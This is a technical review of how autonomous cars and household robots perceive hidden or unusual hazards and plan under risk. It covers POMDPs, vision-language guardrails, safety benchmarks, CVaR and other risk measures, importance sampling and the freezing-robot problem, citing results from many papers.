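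A planner can also relax the worst-case assumption by using probabilities. It can treat the road as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), keeping a probability for each thing that might be hidden and choosing the action with the best average result. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) notes that this makes driving less conservative but does not guarantee safety.

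The method also needs realistic probabilities for each place and time of day, and rare events make the computation difficult. According to Nyberg and colleagues, fast POMDP solvers rely on sampling possible futures and have difficulty handling rare events safely. If 1 row of parked cars in 100,000 hides a child who is about to run out, a solver that samples 1,000 futures will include such a child in only about 1 plan in 100. The other 99 plans will not account for a child unless engineers make the solver sample rare futures more often and correct for the oversampling.

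Whichever method the planner uses, the car has to slow down before it knows whether anyone is there. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) illustrates the resulting delay with counterfactual pairs of simulated scenes. In each pair, a scripted expert slows before a blind spot, and a pedestrian emerges in one scene but not the other. The expert drives identically in both until the pedestrian appears. If no pedestrian appears, it holds the lower speed past the blind spot and then accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared. A car that slowed from 50 to 30 km/h at that same rate, held 30 km/h for 20 metres and then sped back up would lose about 2.4 seconds at each blind spot.

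### Reading precursors

A car can use precursors to decide which blind spots are worth that delay. In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built the PotentialRiskQA dataset from 523 driving scenarios, most of them from public videos and existing datasets. For each scenario, experts marked when the precursor appeared, when the hazard became visible, and when the collision or near-collision happened. The precursor appeared a median of 1.63 seconds before the hazard became visible and about 2.9 seconds before the collision or near-collision.

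For each scenario, two experts wrote a summary of the precursor, the hazard and the link between them. AI models expanded this into a five-step chain that describes the scene, identifies the precursor, infers the risk, suggests a response and gives a simple command such as "slow down and keep lane". Experts checked a tenth of the results. Liu and colleagues then trained seven small vision-language models to produce the whole chain from five video frames from before the hazard was visible. They call the method PR-Reasoner.

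Training improved the models' recommended actions much more than their identification of hidden hazards. For the largest version of Qwen3-VL, the score for recommended actions rose from 0.60 to 0.81 out of 1, while the score for identifying the hidden hazard rose only from 0.36 to 0.39, well within the margin of error. The score for avoiding unsupported claims about risk rose from 0.04 to 0.26, which is still poor. In most of the weak answers that Liu and colleagues inspected, the model had confused road users' positions or actions. Another AI model did the scoring, so small differences may mean little.

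The training also helped in a separate planning test. Liu and colleagues gave a simple planner the model's internal representations of each scene, and the overall score rose from 67.1 to 71.1 out of 100. The planned paths made more progress and scored better on safety, so the model hadn't merely learned to favour caution. Changing only the prompt, without training, made almost no difference. But other traffic in the test did not react to the planned path, so the results could not show whether the car would have avoided more crashes.

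Speed is a serious problem for this approach. The largest model took 2.35 seconds to produce the full chain on a data-centre processor, so in the median case the hazard would be visible before the answer was ready. A model half the size took 1.49 seconds. Leaving out the reasoning and asking only for the command saved only about a third of a second, so most of the delay had other causes.

PotentialRiskQA also can't show how often a precursor is a false alarm, because a hazard follows in every scenario. Drivers brake for many harmless reasons. Suppose a car ahead brakes for no visible reason in 2% of harmless ten-second scenes and in half of the scenes with a hidden obstacle. Such braking is then 25 times as likely in a scene with a hidden obstacle as in a harmless one. Under the illustrative costs given earlier, that is enough evidence to slow slightly but far too little to brake hard. A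 car that slowed slightly every time would still do so needlessly about seven times an hour. To replace these invented percentages with real ones, developers need recordings of unexplained braking that was not followed by a hazard.

Vision-language models without such training do badly at recognising latent hazards, which could become dangerous but haven't yet. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 500 road images from Bangladesh, chosen to include crowded markets, rickshaws and views blocked by buses. Annotators had judged that 404 of the images showed a latent hazard, 41 an immediate one and 55 no major hazard.

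The models correctly classified whether a hazard was present in 88% to 89% of images, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 89%. They classified the timing of the risk correctly in only 1.6% to 12.4% of images, although answering "latent" every time would have scored 81%. MiniCPM-V labelled every image as at least partly an immediate danger, including those with no major hazard. InternVL3 identified none of the 58 most severe cases.

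All three models often recommended slowing down but seldom recommended more specific actions, such as watching a blind spot or not overtaking. Single images show no motion, and only one person initially annotated each image, so some of the errors may reflect debatable labels. Larger models may do better.

### Objects outside the labels

A car may also meet something in plain view that its training labels don't cover. *COOOL* ("Challenge Of Out-Of-Label"; AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) tests this with more than 200 dashcam videos of hazards such as kangaroos, wild boar, smoke and blowing plastic bags. The benchmark has three tasks: detecting when the driver reacts, picking out the hazardous object and naming it. More than 10,000 of the marked hazards measure less than 50 by 50 pixels, so a system that waits for a recognisable shape may respond late.

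*Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving* (Picek, Čermák and Hanzl, 2024) describes the system that came second of 32 in the first competition, where the winner scored 0.573 out of 1 overall. The system treated every object as hazardous unless a classifier recognised it as ordinary traffic or it hardly moved across the picture. It scored 0.570 for picking out hazards but only 0.162 for naming them. The score for picking out hazards matters more, because a car can brake for something it can't name. But that score depended on the organisers supplying boxes around the objects and on every video containing a hazard. On an ordinary road, the same rule would also flag harmless things, such as dogs on leads.

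Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, made the test more realistic by adding ordinary driving clips to COOOL. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, to compare each frame with phrases such as "hazard on the road" and "normal driving scene". Their most sensitive version flagged 99% of the hazard clips but also 66% of the ordinary ones. Requiring agreement between a general hazard phrase and a specific one, such as a phrase about animals, lowered these figures to 92% and 30%. Small changes in wording had large effects; for example, replacing one pair of phrases about roadworks nearly halved the score for that category.

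*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tests a full vision-language model as an observer alongside the main driving software. The model takes about half a second to label a short window of video frames "normal" or "anomaly", and an anomaly would trigger a fail-safe response. On practice clips for the British hazard-perception test, it caught 77% of hazards, against the researchers' target of 90%, and raised false alarms in 84 of 180 normal windows. Only 38% of its alarms were correct, against a target of 80%. A more compressed version had performed well on still images but caught only 11% of the hazards on video, so developers need to repeat such tests after every change made for speed.

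### A fast alarm and a slower judgement

Some designs split the work between a fast alarm that flags anything unusual and a slower language model that assesses whether it is dangerous. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes one such design, called AESOP. The robot stores embeddings (numerical summaries) of its previous ordinary observations, compares each new observation with them, and raises an alarm if none is similar enough. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of ordinary observations would trigger the alarm.

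On a small onboard computer, the alarm took about 0.05 seconds. The language models, which the robot queried over a network, took about 3 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 19 for GPT-4. While the robot waits for an answer, its planner keeps several escape routes open, usually by slowing down. In 500 simulated drone flights with an assumed delay of up to 1.5 seconds, the drone always reached the landing area that the language model chose. A planner that kept escape routes open but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights.

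*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) applies a similar alarm to ships, which usually have more time to react. The alarm runs every one or two seconds. In a small test with hazards edited into photographs, it flagged every hazard and about 4% of ordinary frames.

The table compares the road tests. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of an alarm, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The tests used different hazards and video lengths, so small differences between rows mean little.

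| Alarm and test | Hazards flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Evidence for a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, any phrase, dashcam clips | 99% | 66% | 1.5 to 1 |
| CLIP, two phrases must agree, dashcam clips | 92% | 30% | 3 to 1 |
| Vision-language observer, practice clips | 77% | 47% | 1.7 to 1 |
| AESOP with text descriptions, simulated driving | 95% | 5% | 19 to 1 |
| AESOP with images, familiar simulated routes | 86% | 5% | 17 to 1 |
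| AESOP with images, unfamiliar simulated routes | 99% | 57% | 1.7 to 1 |

Under the illustrative figures given earlier, evidence of 2 to 1 justifies looking longer and 11 to 1 justifies slowing slightly. Only two of these alarms are strong enough to justify slowing, and both results come from favourable simulations. The text version received a perfect list of the objects in view, and the image version had already stored ordinary scenes from the same routes. On new routes, the image version flagged unfamiliar streets as dangerous. A fleet could reduce this problem by first recording ordinary drives in each new area, but fresh snow or a new shopfront might still trigger the alarm. The alarm could also miss a familiar danger, such as a child beside parked cars, because the fleet passes children every day.

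False alarms delay the car even when the language model correctly dismisses them. A car at 50 km/h travels 43 metres in the 3 seconds that GPT-3.5 needed to answer. If it slowed gently to 30 km/h while it waited, each false alarm would delay it by about 2.7 seconds, or 9 seconds if it waited for GPT-4. At ten observations a second, a 5% false-alarm rate flags 1,800 ordinary observations an hour. If these came in runs of 50, the car would slow needlessly 36 times an hour and lose about a minute and a half with GPT-3.5. Newer language models may answer sooner, but how often the car slows depends on the alarm.

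*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) shortens the wait after an alarm by doing the slow reasoning beforehand. During normal operation, a vision-language model marks places where the robot could retreat, such as an empty flat roof for a drone. Another model lists likely kinds of danger, such as high temperature or being near a person. When an alarm sounds, the robot plans a path to one of the marked places, and a fast text-comparison model checks the surroundings against the list.

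In tests with a walking robot in a room under construction, this method could tell an empty ladder from one with someone on it. Its accuracy, averaged over dangerous and safe descriptions, was 90%, compared with 87% for the best model that reasoned on the spot. But the 90% came from the best of three text-comparison models, and the other two reached 73% and 66%. The robot can avoid a danger that isn't on the list only if it closely resembles one that is.

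## Judging hazards in homes and workplaces

Suppose a kitchen robot carries a pan of hot oil from the stove to a worktop while a child plays on the floor. Ordinary obstacle avoidance keeps the arm and pan from touching anything, often with the same small margin around a child as around a chair. Moving the pan ten centimetres above the child's head would count as a success.

The danger depends heavily on what the robot does with the pan. Leaving it on a back burner is fairly safe, but carrying it over the child is dangerous, and dipping a wet ladle into the oil can make it spit. The danger also depends on who is there, since an adult cook will keep clear of the pan but a toddler may reach for the handle. Oil below its smoke point looks much the same hot or cold, so the robot needs a heat sensor or a record that the burner was on.

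Workplaces pose the same problem. Oza, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *See Something, Say Something*, built a patrol robot that rates a knife as a low risk during food preparation and a high risk in a public corridor. It detected hazards with 80% accuracy, compared with 70% for a version that rated each object by its identity alone. A simple list of places where knives are normal might have achieved much of that gain, but Oza and colleagues did not test one.

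### Checking each action before the robot takes it

A guardrail is a separate model that checks each action a robot proposes. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents one for household robots. The guardrail takes an image and a short description of the next action, such as "water the plant", and outputs whether the action is risky, which of seven types of risk applies, and what in the scene causes it. The robot's policy, the model that chooses its actions, can focus on the task and revise its plan when the guardrail flags a risk.

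Choi and colleagues built the training data from 2,400 scenarios, each pairing a hazard with an action that triggers it, such as watering a plant above a power strip. They then made variants. Some added a second hazard, some kept the power strip but changed the action to moving it away, and some kept the watering but removed the power strip. An image generator drew the scenes, and a language model checked that the important objects were in the right places. This produced 15,100 pairs of images and actions, of which 7,300 were harmless, so a network trained on them can't succeed by reacting to every power strip.

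The results on real photographs were poor. The test had 179 risky pairs and 150 harmless ones, so calling every pair risky would score 54.4%. The larger, 4-billion-parameter version of EMBGuard scored 54.3%, and the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58.4%. People scored 85.6% on a sample of 40. EMBGuard scored 71.2% on synthetic images like those it had trained on, where calling everything risky would score 64%.

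Choi and colleagues also tested the guardrails on 59 simulated household tasks, each with one risky step. The table shows misses and false alarms, based on the detection rates in *EMBGUARD*. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of an alarm.

| Guardrail | Risky steps missed | Harmless steps flagged | Evidence for a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 57% | 1.5 to 1 |
| EMBGuard, 2 billion parameters | 23% | 60% | 1.3 to 1 |
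| EMBGuard, 4 billion parameters | 28% | 39% | 1.9 to 1 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 29% | 34% | 2.1 to 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 36% | 29% | 2.2 to 1 |

The larger EMBGuard raised far fewer false alarms than Gemini but missed more than twice as many risky steps. Its main advantage over the other models is its small size. It performed nearly as well as a model eight times as large and took about 0.7 seconds per check on a single graphics card.

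About one step in six was risky in this test. If only one step in 1,000 were risky in a real home, about one in 540 alarms from the larger EMBGuard would be correct. An alarm this unreliable might justify looking again or taking a wider path, but a robot that refused every flagged step would refuse more than a third of the harmless ones.

A guardrail also has to identify the cause of the risk, or the robot may fix the wrong thing. In one example, a robot was about to turn on a stove with a bottle of oil on it. The guardrail wrongly identified the hazard as a pan with an overhanging handle, so the policy chose to adjust the handle. Across the tests, policies chose the right remedy 90% of the time when the guardrail had identified both the type of risk and its cause, 59% when only the cause was wrong, and 28% when both were wrong. When the larger EMBGuard flagged a step, it identified the right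 cause only 23% of the time.

The general-purpose models were also biased towards salient dangers. The commercial ones labelled 65% of crushing, contamination and chemical risks as more visible types, such as fire or sharp objects, compared with 37% for EMBGuard.

EMBGuard would handle only part of the hot-oil problem. Choi and colleagues left out collisions because they consider them the motion planner's job, but here a light bump is dangerous because the oil is hot. The guardrail also evaluates actions described in words, and "carry the pan to the worktop" doesn't specify which side of the child the robot will pass on. It can't yet check the continuous movements that a vision-language-action model outputs.

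*HomeGuard* (2026) describes another guardrail, which locates the relevant objects before judging the risk. It matches commercial models at identifying risks and gives fewer needless warnings, but it covers only static hazards, not moving ones such as a child walking towards the pan.

### What the household benchmarks measure

ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests from Google DeepMind, includes many harmless scenes in its video section, unlike some of the road tests described earlier. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues based its scenarios on American hospital injury reports and robot safety rules, and used AI models to turn them into text, images and video (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025).

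The text section has 319 scenarios, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the likely injury in 92% of cases on average. Scores were lower for judging actions, with top models scoring 74% on an action's effect and 66% on how severe an injury would be after the action. Only six of the scenarios involve no injury, so this section is a weak test of whether models overreact.

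Of the 287 videos, 193 show no realistic injury, and some of these are deliberately confusing. The test scores yes-or-no answers about injury by overall accuracy, which doesn't separate misses from false alarms. A model that always answered "no" would score 67%. Models also had to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos, but a robot that acts half a second late may fail to catch a falling pan.

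The image section tests limits that depend on the robot's body. For example, a model might be told that its robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms and asked to point to the objects it can lift. Models pointed to a forbidden object in 39% to 75% of cases. After Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on only 200 further examples, it violated the limits less often than any other model.

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests timing more closely but has no harmless videos. Its 438 simulated or AI-generated clips show robots doing something dangerous in six parts of a home, not including the kitchen. Annotators marked when the robot visibly began heading towards danger, when harm became unavoidable, and when it occurred. An alarm counts as in time if it comes after the first of these moments and at least 0.2 seconds before the second.

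| Model | Too early | In time | Late, but before impact | Missed or after impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 15% | 9% | 10% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54% | 22% | 15% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 14% | 19% | 29% |
| HD-Guard | 25% | 15% | 28% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 11% | 7% | 26% | 55% |

Every model raised the alarm in time in fewer than a quarter of the clips. The benchmark measures overreaction only by alarms that come too early, which are hard to interpret because the model might have noticed a real precursor or might raise an alarm in almost any room. Testing models on matching clips in which nothing goes wrong would distinguish between these explanations.

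In Pu and colleagues' own system, HD-Guard, a small model labels each frame green, yellow or red and passes yellow cases to a larger model. The system took 3.1 seconds on average to respond. In that time, a robot moving at half a metre a second would carry the pan about another 1.5 metres. To save time, the larger model receives only the last two frames, and in one case the system missed a hazard because the evidence had appeared before them. It could miss hot oil in the same way if the burner had gone out of view.

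Both benchmarks tested models from 2025 or early 2026, and newer models may do better. In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a successor, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to the company's *Evals*, it tests whether an AI agent refuses tasks that exceed a robot's limits, stops the robot when someone comes too close, avoids assigning it tasks it can't do reliably, and asks for help when instructions are unclear. *ARC* (2026) argues that passing it would not certify a whole robot or establish what that robot may do at a particular site.

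### Turning risk into distance

A motion planner needs a distance to keep between the pan and the child, which a yes-or-no guardrail can't provide. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues trained a model to estimate this in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025). Given the object a robot is carrying, the model produces a semantic risk field, which assigns a risk to every point in the camera's view based on what is there and how far away it is.

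The model combines two sources. Seven short videos of one person moving objects around a table show what distances people keep. ChatGPT supplies broader knowledge, having rated about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe together) to 5 (safe). For a pair of objects a distance d apart, the model calculates a safety score

v(d) = F(d) × [1 − e^(−λd) × (1 − P)],

and risk is 1 − v. F(d) is the share of distances in the safe demonstrations that were shorter than d, and P is ChatGPT's rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The exponential term, with λ set to 0.5 per metre, reduces the effect of a bad rating as the objects get further apart. Without it, a rating of 0 would make the pair look completely unsafe even across a room.

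To use the field, the planner finds the distance at which v reaches 0.1 and treats everything closer to the object as solid. An ordinary path planner can then steer around these enlarged objects. If the distances in the demonstrations were spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, so that F(d) = d, a pair that ChatGPT rated completely safe would get a buffer of 10 centimetres, and one rated completely unsafe would get 47 centimetres.

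In 16 tabletop experiments, 14 people rated how risky the robot's movements looked. The risk field's paths got the best rating 134 times out of 224, compared with 13 for a vision-language-action model, 14 for another trained policy and 62 for a human operating the robot remotely. But the two trained policies had learned from only about 30 demonstrations, and ratings of how risky movements look don't show whether the paths would prevent injuries.

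The field also doesn't account for movement. A child running at 10 km/h would cross a 47-centimetre buffer in 0.17 seconds, so a robot carrying hot oil needs to predict where the child could go, as a car does. The risk value isn't a probability of harm either. Chen and colleagues note that its absolute size has no physical meaning, so designers can't compare it directly with the drawbacks of a detour and have to choose the 0.1 threshold some other way.

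### When stopping is dangerous

A robot carrying a pan of oil can't safely brake hard when it detects the child late. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the oil in a pan 24 centimetres wide will rise more than 3 centimetres at the front edge, even before it sloshes. Braking at 1 metre per second squared keeps the rise to about 1.2 centimetres. From half a metre per second, the gentler stop takes 12.5 centimetres instead of about 4, so a robot that moves slowly and keeps a wider margin has room for it.

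Even after a gentle stop, the robot may still be holding hot oil within the child's reach. It needs a fallback, an action that leaves people safer when the robot can't continue. The table gives examples of fallbacks designers might choose.

| Situation | What an abrupt stop could do | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying hot oil near a child | Spill the oil or leave it within reach | Keep the pan level, move it away from the child and put it down |
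| Helping someone out of a bath | Leave the person half-raised without enough support | Keep supporting them, lower them slowly onto a seat and call for help |
| Closing a drawer on someone's fingers | Keep the fingers trapped | Release the pressure and open the drawer |
| Walking on two legs | Make the robot fall, if the stop cuts its power | Keep balancing, step away from people, then crouch or sit |

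A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting its power, a sensible emergency response for many machines, can make it fall. It can also topple with its joints locked. If a robot 1.7 metres tall fell like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second. A two-legged robot should therefore stop or move away while people are still outside the area it could fall on.

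Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says the company's latest robot-reasoning model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume only when the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A robot near people would still need a separate safety function with a known, very low failure rate.

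Timing also affects what a guardrail can do. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists safety systems that block a proposed action or request a new plan, and others that adjust movement commands directly. If a system blocks the robot before it picks up the pan, the pan stays on the stove, but a block halfway across the kitchen leaves the robot holding the oil. Before it sets off, the robot should therefore check that it will have somewhere safe to put the pan at every point along the route, much as the drones described earlier kept escape routes open.

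Warning people is another fallback. Oza and colleagues' robot can speak to people nearby and message those further away, but it took about 12 seconds on average to assess a scene and produce a warning. A prerecorded warning such as "hot pan, stay back" would be much faster, though a toddler might ignore it.

### Standards and field evidence

Standards for these robots are less developed than those for cars. The main international standard for household robots, ISO 13482 on personal care robots, dates from 2014, well before vision-language-action models. *RT-Safe*, a benchmark published in October 2026, still cites that edition. In 2025, an ISO group was drafting a standard for legged robots, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial robots that must balance actively, so it would not set rules for humanoids in homes. Jindal and colleagues drew their robot safety rules partly from industrial standards,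 including the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, but note that those standards were written for traditional automation.

There is also much less evidence from real use than in driving, where researchers have crash investigations and records from fleets on public roads. Choi and colleagues did not test EMBGuard on a physical robot, and *HomeSafe-Bench* uses only simulated and generated video. Chen and colleagues ran 16 robot experiments, and Oza and colleagues ran just over 60 trials across five scenarios. Even 60 trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 5%.

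Hospital reports partly fill the gap by showing how people get hurt at home. But Pu and colleagues point out that robots make different mistakes from people. The reports also leave out the times someone carried a hot pan past a child safely, so on their own they can't provide the prior probability a robot needs to set its alarm threshold.

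## Planning against small chances of great harm without freezing

Even after a robot has estimated how likely each hazard is and how much harm it could do, it still has to choose between paths that combine small certain losses with unlikely terrible ones. The cost rule for a single decision compared average losses. Planners can also summarize the possible losses as a single number in other ways, some of which lead to the opposite choice.

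### One choice under five rules

Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss of 100,000 and otherwise no loss, or route B, which has a certain loss of 12.

Expected loss is the average over all outcomes, weighted by probability. For route A it is 10.

Value at risk (VaR) at 99% is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds on at most 1% of trips. Route A is harmless on far more than 99% of trips, so its VaR is zero.

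Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss across the worst outcomes, here the worst 1%. In 10,000 typical trips on route A, the worst 100 consist of one disaster and 99 harmless trips, so their average loss is 1,000.

A chance constraint limits the probability of an unacceptable outcome, and the planner takes the most efficient option that meets the limit. Worst-case planning considers only the largest possible loss, however improbable.

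| Rule | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 | 12 | A |
| 99% VaR | 0 | 12 | A |
| CVaR over the worst 1% | 1,000 | 12 | B |
| Chance of disaster at most 1 in 1,000 | Allowed | Allowed | A, the cheaper on average |
| Chance of disaster at most 1 in 100,000 | Forbidden | Allowed | B |
| Worst case | 100,000 | 12 | B |

If the disaster were a hundred times worse, route A's VaR would still be zero and each chance constraint would give the same result, because these measures depend on how often a limit is broken, not by how much. CVaR depends on both. If a disaster has probability p and the planner looks at the worst fraction α of outcomes, CVaR multiplies the loss by p/α instead of p, as long as p is smaller than α. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses this arithmetic to stop a driving planner's training from diluting a rare bad outcome.

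If the figures are right, choosing the route with the lower expected loss gives better results over many trips. A fleet that made this trip a million times would lose about 10 million on route A and 12 million on route B. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, object that no passenger would be reassured to hear that a car does not crash on average. But expected loss does count crashes, using the severity the designer assigns to them. A designer who wants more caution can assign a higher severity, though Majumdar and Pavone warn that this easily turns into "cost function hacking".

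A better argument for CVaR is that the robot's probability estimates may be wrong. Route A no longer has the lower expected loss if the true chance of disaster is above 1.2 in 10,000, and nobody can estimate such a small probability to within 20%. CVaR over the worst 1% equals the highest expected loss under any probabilities that make no outcome more than 100 times as likely as the robot estimates, so it protects against underestimating a danger by up to that factor. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, explain that all coherent risk measures, including CVaR, can be written as the highest expected loss over a set of probability distributions.

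A limit on CVaR can also replace a chance constraint. CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same level, so a planner that keeps CVaR within a limit also keeps the probability of exceeding that limit below α. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) makes this substitution, estimating CVaR from sampled futures. The substitution makes the robot more cautious than the chance constraint requires.

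### Axioms for a robot's risk measure

To decide which risk measures are reasonable, Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible losses. They define the robot's risk as the size of this deposit. They first assume that all losses are monetary, then propose six axioms that the deposit should satisfy.

| Axiom | What it means for a robot | Possible objection |
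|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A controller that never costs more than another, whatever happens, is not riskier | Hard to dispute |
| Translation invariance | A certain extra fee of 5 raises the risk by exactly 5 | Depends on pricing every harm in money |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every loss doubles the risk | One crash that kills ten people may seem more than ten times as bad as one that kills one |
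| Subadditivity | Two robots together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks | Unclear for parts of one movement |
| Comonotone additivity | Combining losses that rise and fall together brings no benefit | Same as above |
| Law invariance | Tasks with the same probabilities of the same losses are equally risky | Ignores who suffers the loss |

Majumdar and Pavone themselves raise a doubt about subadditivity and comonotone additivity. A humanoid's controller may penalise both a leaning torso and a wandering gaze, but the robot can't stay upright and hold its gaze as separate tasks, so it is unclear what their separate risks would mean. The objection to law invariance matters more on a road, because a route that puts its passengers at risk gets the same score as one that puts the same number of pedestrians at the same risk.

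Breaking an axiom can lead to absurd choices. Some planners rate a controller by adding the variance of its losses to its average loss. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers in four equally likely situations. The first has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has losses of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but its average plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second, so the planner chooses the second.

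VaR is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of several trips together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. One trip on route A has a 99% VaR of zero, so the separate VaRs of 101 trips add up to zero. But the chance of at least one disaster in 101 independent trips is just over 1%, so their combined VaR is at least 100,000. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets guidelines for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR for measuring market risk.

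Expected loss, CVaR and worst-case loss all satisfy the six axioms, so the axioms don't determine how cautious a robot should be. They do narrow the options, because every measure that satisfies all six is a weighted average of CVaRs over different worst fractions.

### From one step to a whole trip

A limit on the risk at each step, like an error rate per decision, is a poor measure of the risk over a whole trip. If a robot makes 36,000 independent decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 97%.

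Applying CVaR to the total loss of a trip avoids this problem but can make a robot reject a plan that it would accept later, whatever it learned on the way. Suppose it will learn at the first junction which of two equally likely traffic conditions it faces. In one, the plan has three equally likely outcomes, one with a loss 10 above the robot's limit and two with losses 10 below it. In the other, one loss is 4 above the limit and two are 4 below, again equally likely. A robot that averages the worst two thirds of outcomes would find the plan exactly at the limit in either condition and accept it. Before setting off, it would average the worst four of all six outcomes, get 1.5 above the limit and reject the plan.

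Majumdar and Pavone recommend nesting the measure to prevent such reversals. The risk at each step is then that step's loss plus the risk of everything after it, as the robot will judge it at the next step. But the worst 1% of the worst 1% of outcomes is hard to interpret. Pariente and Indelman (2026) also report in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* that the error bounds for computing nested CVaR can grow by a factor of 1/α at every step. At α = 1%, three steps multiply the bound by a million.

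Pariente and Indelman instead apply CVaR only to the robot's uncertainty about its present situation, then add up the risks at each step and average over possible futures. This requires changing only the cost calculation in an existing planner, and the error from sampling future steps no longer depends on α. But the result can greatly understate the risk of the whole trip. Suppose a car encounters a child too late to stop on 1% of trips, and its sensors leave no doubt when this happens. The risk at that step is the full loss, L, but averaging over futures reduces it to 0.01L. CVaR over the worst 1% of whole trips would be L.

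### Sampling the futures that matter

Most planners can't calculate these measures exactly, so they estimate them from sampled futures. *DESPOT* (2016) describes a widely used planner for partially observable problems. The planner draws a fixed number of scenarios, each with a possible starting state and a list of random numbers that determines every later chance event, and tries every sequence of actions in each scenario. With three actions, 18 possible observations and five steps, a full search would have about 459 million endpoints, while a search over 500 scenarios would have at most about 120,000.

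A planner that estimates loss from 500 sampled trips usually misses the disaster on route A. There is a 95% chance that the sample contains no disaster, which makes the estimated loss zero. In most of the remaining cases, the sample contains one disaster and the estimate is 200. The estimates average 10, which is the true expected loss, but no single estimate is close to 10. Using CVaR doesn't help, since the worst 1% of 500 harmless trips is also harmless.

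Importance sampling draws dangerous futures more often than they really occur and gives each a smaller weight to compensate. If a future s has true probability p(s) and the planner draws it with probability q(s), the estimated loss from n samples is

(1/n) × Σ loss(s) × p(s)/q(s).

Suppose the planner samples a disaster half the time when it evaluates route A. Each disaster sample then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and contributes a loss of 20 instead of 100,000. With 500 samples, the estimate is typically within about 0.5 of the true value of 10. Ordinary sampling would need 10,000 times as many samples to be as precise.

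Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, added this method to DESPOT. They show that the best q for judging a given plan is proportional to

p(s) × √(mean² + variance),

where the mean and variance are those of the total reward from state s onwards. A state gets more samples if it is likely, if its outcome is large, or if its outcome is hard to predict.

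In the simplest test, a tiger is behind the right-hand door 1% of the time, and opening that door when the tiger is there incurs a penalty of 10,000. The formula makes the planner sample that state 60% of the time. The new planner was close to optimal with 32 scenarios, while ordinary DESPOT did not match it with 500 scenarios.

Luo and colleagues also drove a small autonomous vehicle among pedestrians on a university plaza, at up to 1.2 metres a second. In a staged scene, a pedestrian walking towards one destination suddenly turned towards another. Ordinary DESPOT had sampled almost no futures that included this turn, so the vehicle accelerated and then needed an emergency stop. With importance sampling, the vehicle held its speed and slowed in time. In 15,000 simulated trials of each planner, importance sampling cut the collision rate to about a quarter of ordinary DESPOT's. Travel times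 were similar, whereas a planner that was merely more cautious would have taken longer.

For the vehicle, Luo and colleagues studied near-collisions and then chose by hand which events to sample more often. They chose sudden changes of direction, repeated brake failures and distracted pedestrians walking into the vehicle. A planner can't oversample a hazard missing from its model. It can also oversample hazards too heavily. If it halves the probability of ordinary events at each of ten steps, a future in which nothing unusual happens gets a weight of 1,024, and a few such futures can dominate the estimate.

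Small samples also make the risk measures harder to tell apart. With 50 sampled futures, CVaR over the worst 1% is just the worst one. *RCSP* (2026) warns that relying on the worst sample lets one noisy prediction make a robot brake, hesitate or take a long detour.

### The freezing robot problem

Excessive caution can stop a robot altogether. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how a robot in a dense crowd may decide that every path forward is unsafe, and calls this the freezing robot problem. *Frozone* (2020) also counts a robot that moves back and forth indefinitely as frozen.

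A robot can freeze partly because its uncertainty about where people will be grows with time. If its planner allows for a person half a metre wide drifting to either side at half a metre a second, that person blocks a strip 2.5 metres wide two seconds ahead, and two people can block a 5-metre corridor. Stricter safety limits make the strips wider. If the error in a person's predicted position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the robot needs a margin of 1.2 metres to keep the chance of a larger error towards it below 1%, and 1.9 metres to reduce that chance to 1 in 10,000.

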